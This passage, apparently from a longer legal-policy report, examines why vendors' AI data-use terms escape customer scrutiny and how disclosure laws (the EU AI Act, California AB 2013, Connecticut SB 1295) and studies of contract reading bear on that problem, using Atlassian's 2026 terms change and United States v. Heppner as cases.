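# Why disclosure fails to protect organisations from AI vendors' data-use terms

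## Data-use terms and how organisations come to accept them

Most organisations now work in software that another company runs. Their customer lists, project plans, support tickets and internal messages sit on a vendor's servers, and a contract sets out what the vendor may do with them. A data-use term is a clause in that contract that lets the vendor do something with the customer's data beyond delivering the service. Such clauses are older than the current wave of AI, but AI has made them more valuable because ordinary business records are useful for building AI systems. The organisations that use these products (adopters, from here on) often accept the terms without anyone reading them.

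One legal response is mandated disclosure, which requires the vendor to give the adopter information but leaves the decision to the adopter. Disclosure can help only if the adopter gets the information in time, understands it and can act on it. How often that happens depends a good deal on what the terms permit and how the adopter accepted them.

### What a data-use term permits

A vendor needs at least permission to deliver the service, though this is not really a data-use term. A ticketing system, for example, has to store tickets, search them and display them to the customer's staff. A vendor that uses the data only for these tasks is a processor under European data-protection law, meaning that it handles personal data on the instructions of a controller, in this case the customer.

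The phrase "service improvement" causes most of the trouble. Customers have long accepted a vendor's right to use their data to maintain and improve the product, which they took to mean fixing bugs, watching for attacks and making pages load faster. National Law Review's *From "Service Improvement" to AI Exploitation* (2026), written for customers' lawyers, warns that a vendor may now read the same words as permission to train AI systems or to build features from patterns in customers' records. *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026), from the business news outlet PYMNTS, makes the same point about "build" and "enhance". The National Law Review piece cites no court that has accepted this reading, so it is unclear how much the old wording permits. In practice, the vendor applies its own reading on its own servers, and the customer can object only after finding out.

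Training an AI model means gradually adjusting the very large set of numbers that make it up so that its outputs better fit example data, which then influences what the model later does. If a vendor trains a shared model on one customer's support tickets, those tickets improve the answers that everyone receives, including the customer's competitors, whereas with a private model they improve the answers that the customer's own staff receive. *Key Considerations When Allowing a Vendor to Train Its AI Models*, from the law firm Morgan Lewis, advises customers to ask whether training takes place on shared or dedicated models, and treats vendors that keep a separate model for each customer as lower risk.

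A vendor can also use one customer's data to benefit others without training a model. It might pool many customers' sales records into an industry benchmark and sell the comparison back to them, or pass details from one customer's records to another, as the marketing-software company HubSpot seemed ready to do in 2026 before it reversed course. How a contract labels the data matters as much as how it labels the use. *Your SaaS Contract May Be Training Someone Else's AI on Your IP*, from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, notes that "non-personal usage data" often includes signals the vendor derives from the content itself, as well as records of who logged in and when.

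Broad data-use terms are common, though nobody has measured very precisely how common. The figure in circulation comes from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies technology contracts. *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* (Mack, March 2025) reported from TermScout's data that 92% of AI contracts claim rights over customer data beyond what the service requires, against a market average of 63%. Mack describes the AI contracts as a sampling and does not say how many there were. The measure also counts any right beyond delivering the service, so a clause permitting usage statistics counts the same as one permitting the training of a shared model. TermScout's *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* acknowledges that the market has not settled on training, with some vendors ruling it out and others reserving broad rights for service improvement. The 92%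 figure is therefore decent evidence that AI vendors usually ask for more rights than they need, but it does not show how many train on customers' data.

### Why training is hard to undo

A vendor can delete its copy of a customer's file, but removing the file's influence from a model trained on it is harder. During training, each document slightly changes many of the model's parameters, other documents change the same parameters, and no index records which document caused which change. The dependable way to remove one customer's influence is to retrain the model without that customer's data. This costs money, and few customers are in a position to demand it.

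Brown (2026), in *Customer data for AI use*, describes an imaginary manufacturer that gives an AI vendor twenty years of equipment-failure records. The vendor strips out names, customer identifiers and serial numbers. A model can still learn from the remaining data that a certain combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance history tends to predict a breakdown three weeks ahead. If the vendor trains a shared model on the records, rival manufacturers may get better predictions without seeing them. Brown, a technology lawyer, calls this a knowledge leak and observes that two familiar protections do little against it. A clause confirming that the customer owns its data does not stop the vendor from learning from the data, and a clause requiring deletion at the end of the contract removes the source material but does not change the trained model. Morgan Lewis likewise notes that a company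 may keep title to its raw data while the vendor indefinitely keeps what its models learned.

Anonymisation does not help much here either. It protects the people in the records, which matters for privacy law, but the manufacturer's loss in Brown's example has nothing to do with people.

Most customers' data may contribute very little to a large shared model. Brown's example is hypothetical, and he offers no documented case of a competitor gaining in this way. The worry is strongest when a vendor serves a single industry, where a handful of customers supply most of the data and also compete with one another. For every customer, though, refusing after training has begun is less useful than refusing beforehand, so information that reaches an adopter late may be of little use.

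### The routes to acceptance

Large adopters sometimes negotiate. Their lawyers can ask for a ban on training, a requirement of prior consent, or a limit to models that serve only the customer. According to the National Law Review piece, many vendors will narrow their wording when a customer frames the issue clearly. But a contract negotiated years ago may still contain the old "improve" clause, which nobody thought worth disputing at the time, and may refer to online documents that the vendor can revise.

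Smaller adopters rarely negotiate. They accept by clickwrap, meaning terms that a user accepts by clicking a button or ticking a box, whether or not they have opened them. The Customer Agreement of Atlassian (2026), the company behind the task tracker Jira and the document system Confluence, is a typical example. It binds the customer when someone clicks "Agree" or simply uses the product, and a person who accepts with a work email address binds their employer. The agreement also makes the customer responsible for the orders its users place and the apps they enable. An employee who wants to try a planning tool can therefore commit the whole company without the legal department knowing, at least on the face of the contract.

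The clause that matters to the adopter may not be in the document it clicks to accept. Atlassian's Customer Agreement covers the use of customer data in one sentence, which refers the reader to a section of a schedule of a separate data processing addendum. AI features fall under another document, the AI Terms. Someone who read the whole Customer Agreement would not learn whether Atlassian trains on customer data.

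Linked documents also change. In a unilateral change of terms, the vendor rewrites the contract and the customer accepts by continuing to use the service. Vendors have long reserved this right; Atlassian (2014) did so in the opening paragraph of its agreement. Atlassian's *Archives* list four versions of the Customer Agreement between April 2024 and August 2026. A fifth followed on 17 August 2026 and a sixth on 1 October, making six in two and a half years. Customers can struggle to keep up. In *Customer terms on your website date*, a May 2026 post on Atlassian's forum, customer Smith (2026) asked why the terms on the website carried an August date and where the current ones were. Another user found them in the archive.

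The law puts some limit on changes to data-use terms. PYMNTS notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, warned in February 2024 that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it collects data under one set of privacy commitments and then quietly rewrites them to allow AI training. Because the warning is about quiet changes, a vendor that announces its change prominently and well in advance is in a much stronger legal position, whatever the change contains.

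New terms often come with a new feature. For example, a vendor adds an AI assistant to a customer database or document editor that the adopter bought, and put through its purchasing review, years ago. According to the National Law Review piece, vendors introduce the terms for such features through feature notices, linked policies and product-specific terms, and seldom through a negotiated amendment. Because the adopter isn't buying anything, nothing triggers another purchasing review.

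The remaining route bypasses the organisation through employees' personal accounts. When an employee pastes a draft contract or a spreadsheet into a personal chatbot account, the terms that apply are the ones the employee accepted as a consumer. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave users of the Free, Pro and Max plans of its Claude chatbot a choice over whether the company may use their data to improve its models, with five-year retention for those who agree. The August 2025 update did not apply to services sold under Anthropic's commercial terms, such as Claude for Work. An employer may therefore hold a business contract that the update did not change while its staff do the same work from their own accounts under consumer terms. In those accounts the employee makes the choice about training, so a notice to the employer would not reach the person deciding.

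### Atlassian's change of 17 August 2026

Atlassian's 2026 revision of its terms shows most of these features, and the company documented it unusually well. Previously, Atlassian used what customers typed into its products to improve each customer's own experience, for instance by finding similar content within that customer's pages. According to its *Data contribution FAQs*, from 17 August it would use the data to improve its apps and AI for all customers. Some of this is training in the strict sense. For example, Atlassian says it would use common search keywords to train its search models.

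The change covers two kinds of data. In-app data is the content that users create, such as the text of a Confluence page or the comments on a Jira task. Metadata reveals more than its name suggests. It includes statistical characteristics and derivatives of the in-app data, such as how complex a page is, as well as "common patterns", the phrases, keywords and topics that Atlassian extracts from search queries and from conversations with Rovo, its AI assistant. Atlassian removes names and email addresses from both kinds, aggregates the data, and leaves out rare phrases that might be unique to one customer.

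What a customer can refuse depends on its plan tier, that is, on which price level of the product it has bought. It also depends on whether the setting is opt-out, where the use goes ahead unless the customer refuses, or opt-in, where it goes ahead only if the customer agrees. The positions in Atlassian's *Data contribution settings* are these:

| Plan tier | Metadata by default | Can the customer refuse? | In-app data by default | Can the customer change it? |
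|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | On | No | On | Yes, to off |
| Standard | On | No | On | Yes, to off |
| Premium | On | No | Off | Yes, to on |
| Enterprise | On | Yes | Off | Yes, to on |

Press coverage was unclear about these rules. The headline of The Stack's *Atlassian to train AI on data from all but its top-paying users* suggests that Enterprise customers are exempt, and according to its summary, only the highest-paying users can opt out. Atlassian's table contradicts both. Enterprise customers contribute metadata until an administrator turns the setting off, and customers on the Free plan can opt out of contributing in-app data. ITdaily's *Atlassian to use customer data for AI training* correctly reported that only Enterprise customers can change the metadata setting. An Enterprise customer that relied on The Stack's headline might well have left the setting on, believing it had nothing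 to do.

The smaller rules also take effort to follow. The highest active plan in a customer's account sets the defaults for the whole account, and a free trial counts as a plan. A company with two separate accounts has to manage each one. Atlassian waits 30 days before using data from a newly added app, but it starts using data from a new space (a section of an existing app) at once. A customer that moves from Enterprise to a cheaper plan can no longer refuse to contribute metadata, and Atlassian turns the contribution on after 30 days' notice. Atlassian excludes government bodies, accounts that must comply with HIPAA (the US health-privacy law) and certain financial customers, but not schools and universities, even government-run ones.

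Atlassian gave proper warning of these changes. According to the advance notice in its *Data practices built for responsible AI*, the settings would begin to appear on 16 April 2026, every affected customer would have them by 19 May, and the new use would start 90 days later. According to the current version, the change took effect on schedule on 17 August 2026, with the same defaults as before.

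Opting out also has some retroactive effect. Atlassian's *Understand data contribution* commits the company to removing that customer's in-app data from the relevant datasets within 30 days and the derived attributes within 90, and to retraining any models it trained on that data. This addresses much of the difficulty that Brown describes. However, Atlassian may keep data that it has aggregated until it no longer relates to an individual customer, including common patterns, for up to seven years.

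Atlassian's disclosure was close to a model case, with four months' notice, a table of defaults, a demonstration video and a settings page. A company on the Premium plan that read every word learned that Atlassian would use its metadata, including patterns from its staff's conversations with the AI assistant, and that it could not refuse. It could pay for Enterprise or leave. Under the present Customer Agreement, a customer may leave at any time, but after the first 30 days it gets no refund for the rest of its term, and any unpaid fees fall due immediately. Careful reading helped a Standard customer more, because it could at least turn off the use of its in-app data, provided that someone with administrator rights saw the notice and acted on it.

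The agreement also requires the customer to make all the disclosures and obtain all the consents that Atlassian needs to use the data. A consultancy that keeps its clients' documents in Confluence has thus promised that its clients do not object, and it may well not know that it has made this promise.

### *United States v. Heppner*

A criminal case in New York shows a more concrete cost than the commercial and somewhat speculative ones described so far. In 2025, Bradley Heppner, the former chairman of the financial company GWG Holdings, learned that federal prosecutors were investigating him for fraud. Without any suggestion from his lawyers, he used Claude to prepare reports on his defence strategy and the arguments he might make. Some of the information he typed in had come from his lawyers. When FBI agents arrested him that November, they searched his home and seized about thirty-one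 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers claimed that the documents were covered by attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between client and lawyer from disclosure to prosecutors.

In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the privilege claim in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026) for three reasons. First, Claude is not a lawyer, so the exchanges were not communications between a client and a lawyer. Second, they were not confidential, partly because Heppner had shared them with a third party and partly because, under Anthropic's privacy policy, the company collects what users type and what Claude answers, uses both for training, and reserves the right to disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Third, Heppner had not consulted Claude to obtain legal advice from it, though Rakoff thought this point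 was closer than the others. Rakoff also rejected a claim under the work-product doctrine, which protects materials that lawyers or their agents prepare for litigation, because Heppner had acted on his own.

Heppner would have lost even if the chatbot's privacy policy had been spotless. Rakoff wrote that his first reason alone defeated the privilege claim, and Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* likewise describes the three grounds as independent. The policy did, however, weigh heavily in his finding on confidentiality. A critic writing in Lawfare objects that Rakoff treated its formal terms as decisive, and points out that courts generally let a company store privileged documents with a cloud provider without losing the privilege, as long as the provider takes reasonable steps to keep them confidential. The law firm Cahill adds that the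 court never considered that Claude's users could refuse to have their data used for training.

In his opinion, Rakoff did not ask whether Heppner had read the policy; it was enough that users of Claude consent to it. It also did not matter whether Anthropic had disclosed anything, and the government got the documents from Heppner's home. The mere reservation of rights in the policy counted against Heppner, even though he may never have opened it.

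The ruling can't be assumed to apply to organisations. Heppner was an individual using what the court called a publicly available platform, without direction from his lawyers. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that the decision left open whether a non-public tool or a different provider's privacy policy would change the analysis, among other questions. It also notes a contrasting ruling from a federal court in Michigan about a litigant who used ChatGPT and had no lawyer. A company's privilege belongs to the company, and nobody asked Rakoff whether one employee with a personal account could lose it. The case is also unfinished. Kelly (2026) reports in *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* that a jury convicted Heppner on four charges in May, that the court postponed his sentencing in October without setting a new date, and that he reportedly plans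 to appeal.

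## What training-data disclosure laws tell a business customer

Anthropic had published the privacy policy that counted against Heppner, and Atlassian announced its change four months in advance. A law requiring more disclosure would have changed little in either case. But many vendors tell their customers much less, and legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to require AI developers to publish information about training data.

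### The argument for disclosure

Mandatory disclosure is easy for vendors, who already know how they use data, and it leaves the decision with the customer. The regulator doesn't have to decide which uses are acceptable, and customers with different needs can choose differently. A law firm may refuse to let a vendor train on its data, while a florist may agree in return for a cheaper product.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) quotes the training-data bill's author as saying that consumers could use the information to judge whether they trust an AI system, compare it with its competitors, or guard against its weaknesses. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a similar argument to a federal appeals court in July 2026, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The EU's transparency rules for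 online platforms are based on much the same reasoning.

For disclosure to protect organisations from data-use terms, five conditions must all hold:

1. The vendor discloses accurately what it does with customers' data.
2. Someone who can act for the organisation sees the disclosure.
3. That person understands it.
4. The organisation can refuse the use, or leave.
5. The vendor changes its terms when customers refuse or leave.

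An adopter that reads a notice and switches off a setting protects itself even if the vendor's terms stay the same. Disclosure laws are also meant to help the many adopters that never open the notice, and those adopters benefit only if the vendor changes its terms in response to the customers who read it.

If each of the five conditions held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). These numbers are only an illustration, and the conditions are not really independent. A bank with a purchasing department is more likely than a ten-person consultancy to notice a change, understand it and have the bargaining power to refuse it. So disclosure is probably most useful to customers that could have negotiated without it.

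A legislature can order a vendor to disclose accurately, but it has much less control over whether anyone reads the disclosure. A law that only requires disclosure also doesn't give customers a right to refuse if the vendor offers none. Atlassian's Premium customers, for example, could learn how their metadata was used but could not stop it.

### Two questions about training

Someone deciding whether to rely on an AI product might ask what the developer trained the model on, while someone deciding whether to put client files into it would ask whether the vendor will train on their data. The answers help different people, though legislators and commentators often treat these as one question about transparency.

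Information about what a developer trained a model on describes the past and is the same for everyone. It is useful to an illustrator who suspects that a developer copied her drawings, a researcher looking for bias, or a company that wants to know whether a model has seen enough German contract law to be useful. Whether a vendor will train on a particular customer's data in the future can vary by account, depending on the plan tier, the settings and any negotiated terms.

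A developer can be open about how it uses what people type into its chatbot but say little about what is in its training data. Incogni, which sells a service for removing personal data from the internet, assessed the best-known chatbots in its *Gen AI and LLM Data Privacy Ranking 2026* (2026). It rated ChatGPT's privacy policy the most transparent, including on how chats are used. It also found that most companies do not clearly explain whether their training data may include personal information from websites or social media.

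A published training-data summary gives a business customer some help when it lists data from the developer's own users among its sources. The customer then knows that the developer has trained on some users' data, and may guess that it will do so again.

### Three disclosure laws compared

The table lists the main provisions of three laws that require some disclosure about training. The last two rows matter most to an adopter.

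| | EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | California AB 2013 | Connecticut SB 1295 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Developers of generative AI for public use | Businesses subject to the state's privacy act |
| What | A summary of the training content | A high-level summary of the datasets, on twelve topics | Whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models |
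| To whom | The public | The public, on the developer's website | Consumers, in the privacy notice |
| Since | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | July 2026 |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the statute; probably unfair-competition law | Action by the state attorney general |
| Question answered | What did the developer train on? | What did the developer train on? | Does this business train on personal data? |
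| Position of a company | Can read the summary and complain to the regulator | Can read the summary | Not a consumer under the act |

### The EU's summaries of training content

Article 53(1)(d) applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data* records that the duty to publish a summary of training data began on 2 August 2025, with more time allowed for models already on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary should help parties with legitimate interests to exercise their rights. That explanation gives copyright holders as the example and does not mention business customers.

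Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (July 2025). The Commission describes the form as a "common minimal baseline", so providers may publish more than it requires.

The form has a separate section for user data, where a provider must state whether it trained the model on people's interactions with it, such as their prompts, and whether it trained on data from users of its other products. If it used data from other products, it describes those products in general terms.

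Suppose a company keeps its documents in an office suite whose maker also develops a general-purpose model. If the maker discloses in its training-data summary that it used data from its other products, and names the office suite, that is useful to the company. But the company still doesn't know whether the maker left out business accounts or will use the same source for its next model. The summary also accompanies a finished model, so the company sees it only after the training has happened.

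Most vendors of business software will never have to publish a summary, because they do not develop general-purpose models. A vendor that trains a search-ranking model on what its customers type, as Atlassian does, probably has no such duty. The AI Act's other transparency rules, in Article 50, cover matters such as telling people that they are talking to a machine and labelling AI-generated images, rather than disclosing training data.

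For the first year, no one could enforce the duty. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers and restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for the Act, sent providers its first formal requests for information. Although these were headed "Simple request for information", Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were not very simple.

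Any natural or legal person, including a company, can now report a suspected breach within the AI Office's remit, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Downstream providers, the companies that build someone else's model into their own systems, have a separate channel for reporting failings in technical documentation, copyright policy and security. An ordinary adopter can use only the general channel, and a successful complaint about a summary is likely to bring at most a better summary. Article 53(1)(d) gives the adopter no right to keep its data out of the next model.

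### California's AB 2013

California's law applies to more software companies than the EU's. According to AGORA's copy of the law, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), a developer must post a summary of its training data before it makes a generative AI system, or a substantial update to one, publicly available to Californians. The duty covers systems released since January 2022, whether free or paid. "Developer" includes anyone who substantially modifies a system, and "train" includes fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of data. So a software company that licenses a language model and fine-tunes it on its customers' support tickets may well have to publish a summary, whereas the EU duty would usually apply only to the company that built the model.

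AB 2013 covers only generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. A model that ranks search results or predicts when a machine will break down is not clearly covered, even if it was trained on a lot of customer data.

The bill's definition of a developer also became narrower. The June 2024 version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed covered anyone who made an AI system "for use by a third party for free or for a fee", which would plainly have included software for companies. The enacted law replaced this with "for use by members of the public". Whether that covers a product sold only to businesses is open to argument. The statute excludes only a developer's affiliates and a hospital's medical staff from "the public", which suggests that ordinary business customers still count. No court appears to have ruled on the point.

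The twelve topics in the law have little to do with business data. Take Brown's imaginary manufacturer, whose vendor trained a model on twenty years of its equipment-failure records:

- The developer must state whether its datasets include personal information, but under California law that means information about a consumer or household, and failure records contain none.
- It must state whether they include aggregate consumer information. They don't.
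- It must state whether they include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent. The list omits trade secrets, which is how the manufacturer would probably protect its records. A large dataset will almost always contain something under copyright, so a "yes" would tell the manufacturer nothing.
- It must give the sources or owners of the datasets, which could expose the practice if the developer wrote "customers' maintenance records" and would not if it wrote "proprietary industrial data".

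The developer must also state the period in which it collected the data and whether collection is continuing. If it lists user data and says collection is continuing, a customer has a fairly good hint that its own data will be used in future training.

The first summaries have been general. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources: public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data (data that a program generates). OpenAI dates the start of its collection to around 2018. "Information from users" describes the company as a whole, so a customer can't learn from it whether its own data is used. Providers typically don't train on data from their business plans by default, according to Chen (2026), in *AI Privacy Gap Found in 63% of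 Free AI Tools Character*, while consumer ChatGPT may use what people submit. A company that relied on the summary alone might worry needlessly if it has a business plan, or wrongly assume that its contract protected it when its staff use free accounts.

It is unsettled how much detail California can demand. The law requires a "high-level summary", and Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that it does not define the term. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, legislators inserted the term in place of a more burdensome requirement, and courts will have to decide what it means. The statute also has no penalty clause. Popular AI reports that a legislative committee identified the state's Unfair Competition Law as the likely means of enforcement, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money from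 that law's fund to monitor compliance.

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that the law is too vague, and that compulsory disclosure of trade secrets amounts to taking its property. Even a partial account of its sources, the company contends, could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

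In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard argument on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, so developers must still comply. Its ruling will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, leaving the constitutional questions open.

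CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports AB 2013, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming trade-secret protection for personal data, commercial information and copyrighted work that it obtained from others. If courts accepted the claim, a developer could cite its own trade secrets to avoid telling a customer that it had trained on the customer's trade secrets. No court has accepted xAI's arguments so far, and CAIDP notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are already working to comply with the law.

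### Connecticut's SB 1295

Connecticut's legislature came closer to the question an adopter would ask. SB 1295, a 2025 amendment to the state's data privacy act, requires a business to state in its privacy notice whether it collects, uses or sells personal data to train large language models. The disclosure covers the business's current practice and appears where a careful customer would look for it. The requirement applies to ordinary companies as well as AI developers.

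The act protects consumers, though, and its definition of a consumer excludes people acting in a commercial or employment context. An accountant who types a client's figures into a tool at work is not a consumer under the act, and neither is her firm. The duty also covers only personal data and only large language models, so the equipment-failure records fall outside it on both counts. An adopter can read the notice and may learn something from it, but a vendor could truthfully describe there how it treats consumers' data and cover its business customers in a separate contract.

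The attorney general enforces the act, and individuals cannot sue under it. A business customer that suspects a vendor of making a false statement can only report it to the attorney general.

None of the three laws limits what a vendor may do with business data once it has made the required disclosure. Article 13 of the EU Data Act, by contrast, makes certain unfair data terms between businesses unenforceable, even if they were disclosed.

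### False statements and quiet changes

In the United States, the main general check on false statements by vendors, including false disclosures, is the law against deception. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Broadly, a practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. A clear example is a vendor that promises not to train on customers' files and then does so.

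A quiet change of terms is less obviously deceptive, because the published terms may be accurate at any given moment. The deception occurs when a vendor rewrites its promise and applies the new version to data it already holds, which the FTC warned about in February 2024. According to Barnes & Thornburg's summary, the agency was concerned with changes that materially expand the use of data, particularly where the vendor had earlier emphasised privacy.

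The warning was guidance from the FTC's staff and created no new rule. It rests on a statute that is still in force, so a vendor that makes a quiet retroactive change today runs the same legal risk as it did in 2024. The practical risk depends on whether the current commissioners want to bring such cases. They have not abandoned disclosure as a remedy, at least in related areas. Chen reports that in August 2026 the agency issued a draft policy statement that would require companies that personalise prices with AI to disclose the practice and the data behind it.

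Deception law also gives vendors a reason to be vague, because it punishes the breach of a clear promise much more readily than the breach of a vague one. A vendor that told customers in 2023 "we will never train on your data" has a legal problem if it starts doing so, while a vendor that reserved the right to "improve our services" can argue that its old wording already covered training. Vendors that make a firm commitment anyway usually do so because customers demand it or because it helps sales.

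The FTC Act gives business customers some protection, since the FTC has treated small businesses as consumers in past cases, but they cannot bring a claim under it themselves. A large customer with a negotiated contract would normally sue for breach of that contract instead.

### How often vendors disclose nothing

In August 2026 Cybernews, an outlet that covers and reviews security products, ranked 500 AI companies from 36 countries. According to Electronic Specifier's *Which AI companies are most trustworthy?*, each company's score from 0 to 100 combined four weighted categories: security, data privacy, organisational transparency and public perception. For the privacy category, the researchers read every company's privacy policy and assessed how clearly it explained data collection, sharing, use and retention.

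They found that 42% of the companies did not mention training on user data in their policies, and another 21% mentioned it too vaguely to be informative. Both figures must be shares of the whole sample, because they add up to the 63% that failed the test, although Compare the Cloud's *Two Thirds of AI Companies Won't Tell You Whether They Train* words the 42% as a share of the companies that failed. That makes about 210 companies with no mention, 105 with a vague one and 185 with a clear one. In addition, 65% did not clearly disclose how long they keep user data.

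A company may omit the subject because it does no training, so the figures don't show that 63% of AI companies are training in secret. Chen's title presents the finding as one about "free AI tools", but Cybernews counted companies and examined their policies, not their use of data. The method also suits consumers better than organisations, because privacy policies deal mainly with personal data. Vendors tend to put their commitments to business customers in the commercial terms or the data processing addendum, as Atlassian does. Some of the 210 companies probably address training in a document that Cybernews had no reason to open. Even so, a customer who looks in the obvious place, the privacy policy, will find nothing useful about training at nearly two in three of these companies, which is a serious failure of the condition on which all the others depend.

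The largest developers' privacy policies leave their use of data unclear. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) analysed all the relevant policies of six leading US developers, using a coding scheme based mainly on California's consumer privacy law. They concluded that all six "appear to" train on their users' chats. That they still had to write "appear" after such a systematic analysis suggests how much the policies leave open. Stanford University (2025) notes in its summary of the work that some of the companies let consumers opt out, and that the documentation often makes it difficult for users to understand their rights. The study covers consumer policies and consumer law, so its findings apply only partly to business contracts.

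Regulation seems to change what developers publish. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) tracked edits to LLM privacy policies and found that product releases and regulatory actions were the main drivers. Many of the edits were to sections on the data companies collect directly from users, which an adopter would want to see updated. But the policies also became substantially longer, were still highly vague, and took a college education to read. Legislators can apparently get developers to publish more, though a customer with limited time may be no better informed.

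## Whether buyers read the terms

A longer policy helps only the people who read it, and hardly any consumers do. Researchers have measured this by recording which pages people visit before they buy software and by hiding absurd clauses in the terms of an invented website. Organisations may well read terms more often, because they employ lawyers and purchasing staff and have more at stake, but few researchers have studied whether they do.

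### Shoppers on software sites

In January 2007 an online research company recorded which web pages a large panel of American households opened, and for how long. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) used records of this kind to follow 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 potential buyers opened the end-user licence agreement, the contract that says what a buyer may do with the software and what the seller is liable for, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

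*Will Increased Disclosure Help?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2011) found that the share of software shoppers who read the terms was close to zero under every definition of a shopper it used. The definition affects the figure because many people visit a software company's site to find a patch, a manual or the quarterly accounts. The loosest definition included anyone who opened at least two pages on the site, a stricter one required five pages, and the strictest covered only people who had started to check out. The paper also counted visits in two ways, either as a single sitting that ended after thirty minutes of inactivity or as everything one person did on one company's site in a month, since people often return several times before buying.

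The researchers counted anyone who stayed on the licence page for one second as a reader, although the average licence ran to about 2,300 words, which takes eight or nine minutes to read. Some of those visitors had probably clicked by accident. The researchers also chose a market where readers should be relatively common, because the licence affects what a software buyer gets and products are easy to compare online.

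In the 2009 draft of the paper, Bakos and colleagues report that older and richer shoppers were more likely to be among the few who opened a licence, and that people looked more often when the seller was small or offered free software. They suggest that buyers may reasonably rely on the reputation of an established company. But reputation is a poor substitute for reading data-use terms. Atlassian is a well-established business software company, and its new defaults applied to every customer that had not changed them.

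These records are nearly twenty years old. Licences in 2007 mostly covered matters such as warranties and which court would hear a dispute, and buyers today may care much more about AI training. But those who do still have to open the document to find out what it permits.

The software company PC Pitstop once tested whether its customers read its licence by adding a clause that offered a reward, possibly money, to people who read that section and got in touch. According to *The No-Reading Problem* (2014), an article in the Stanford Law Review, four months passed before anyone claimed the $1,000 prize.

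### Making the terms more prominent

The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and academics that drafts model legal rules, took the view in its 2009 principles for software contracts that people might read the terms if sellers made them harder to miss. It asked online sellers to use clickwrap, with the terms beside the button the buyer clicks to agree. The main alternative at the time was browsewrap, where the terms sit behind a link that the buyer can ignore.

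Marotta-Wurgler's 2011 article compares the two for 47,399 households that visited 81 software retailers. The table shows how often visitors opened the licence, counting each sitting as one visit. "Clickwrap" here means a box to tick next to a link to the terms, which was by far the most common form.

| Who counts as a shopper | Clickwrap: visits in which the licence was opened | Browsewrap: visits in which the licence was opened |
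|---|---|---|
| Opened at least 2 pages | 8 of 11,184 (0.07%) | 40 of 120,545 (0.03%) |
| Opened at least 5 pages | 7 of 4,513 (0.16%) | 37 of 67,769 (0.05%) |
| Started to check out | 2 of 381 (0.52%) | 4 of 4,485 (0.09%) |

The highest readership rate came from combining each person's visits over the month. Of 205 people who started to check out at a clickwrap seller, and so had to agree to the licence explicitly, three opened it. Averaged over all her definitions, clickwrap raised readership by 0.36 percentage points, or about one extra reader for every 278 shoppers. This may overstate the effect. After she adjusted for differences between companies, products and shoppers, the effect was slightly negative under the two looser definitions and too small to distinguish from zero at the checkout.

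Three of the retailers displayed the whole licence in a scrolling box on the checkout page. The median visitor spent 65 seconds on that page, including time spent entering personal or payment details.

*Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012), the wider study behind this comparison, confirms that prominence had little effect on readership. In addition, people who read the licence were just as likely to buy the product when its terms were one-sided. They may not have understood what they read, may have thought the harsh clauses would never affect them, or may have expected every competitor's licence to be just as bad.

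This second result probably rests on the few people who opened a licence voluntarily, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. The result also applies only partly to data-use terms. A shopper in 2007 who disliked a licence could do little except refuse to buy, but an organisation that finds an opt-out can use it and keep the product, which a study of purchases would not detect.

### The NameDrop experiments

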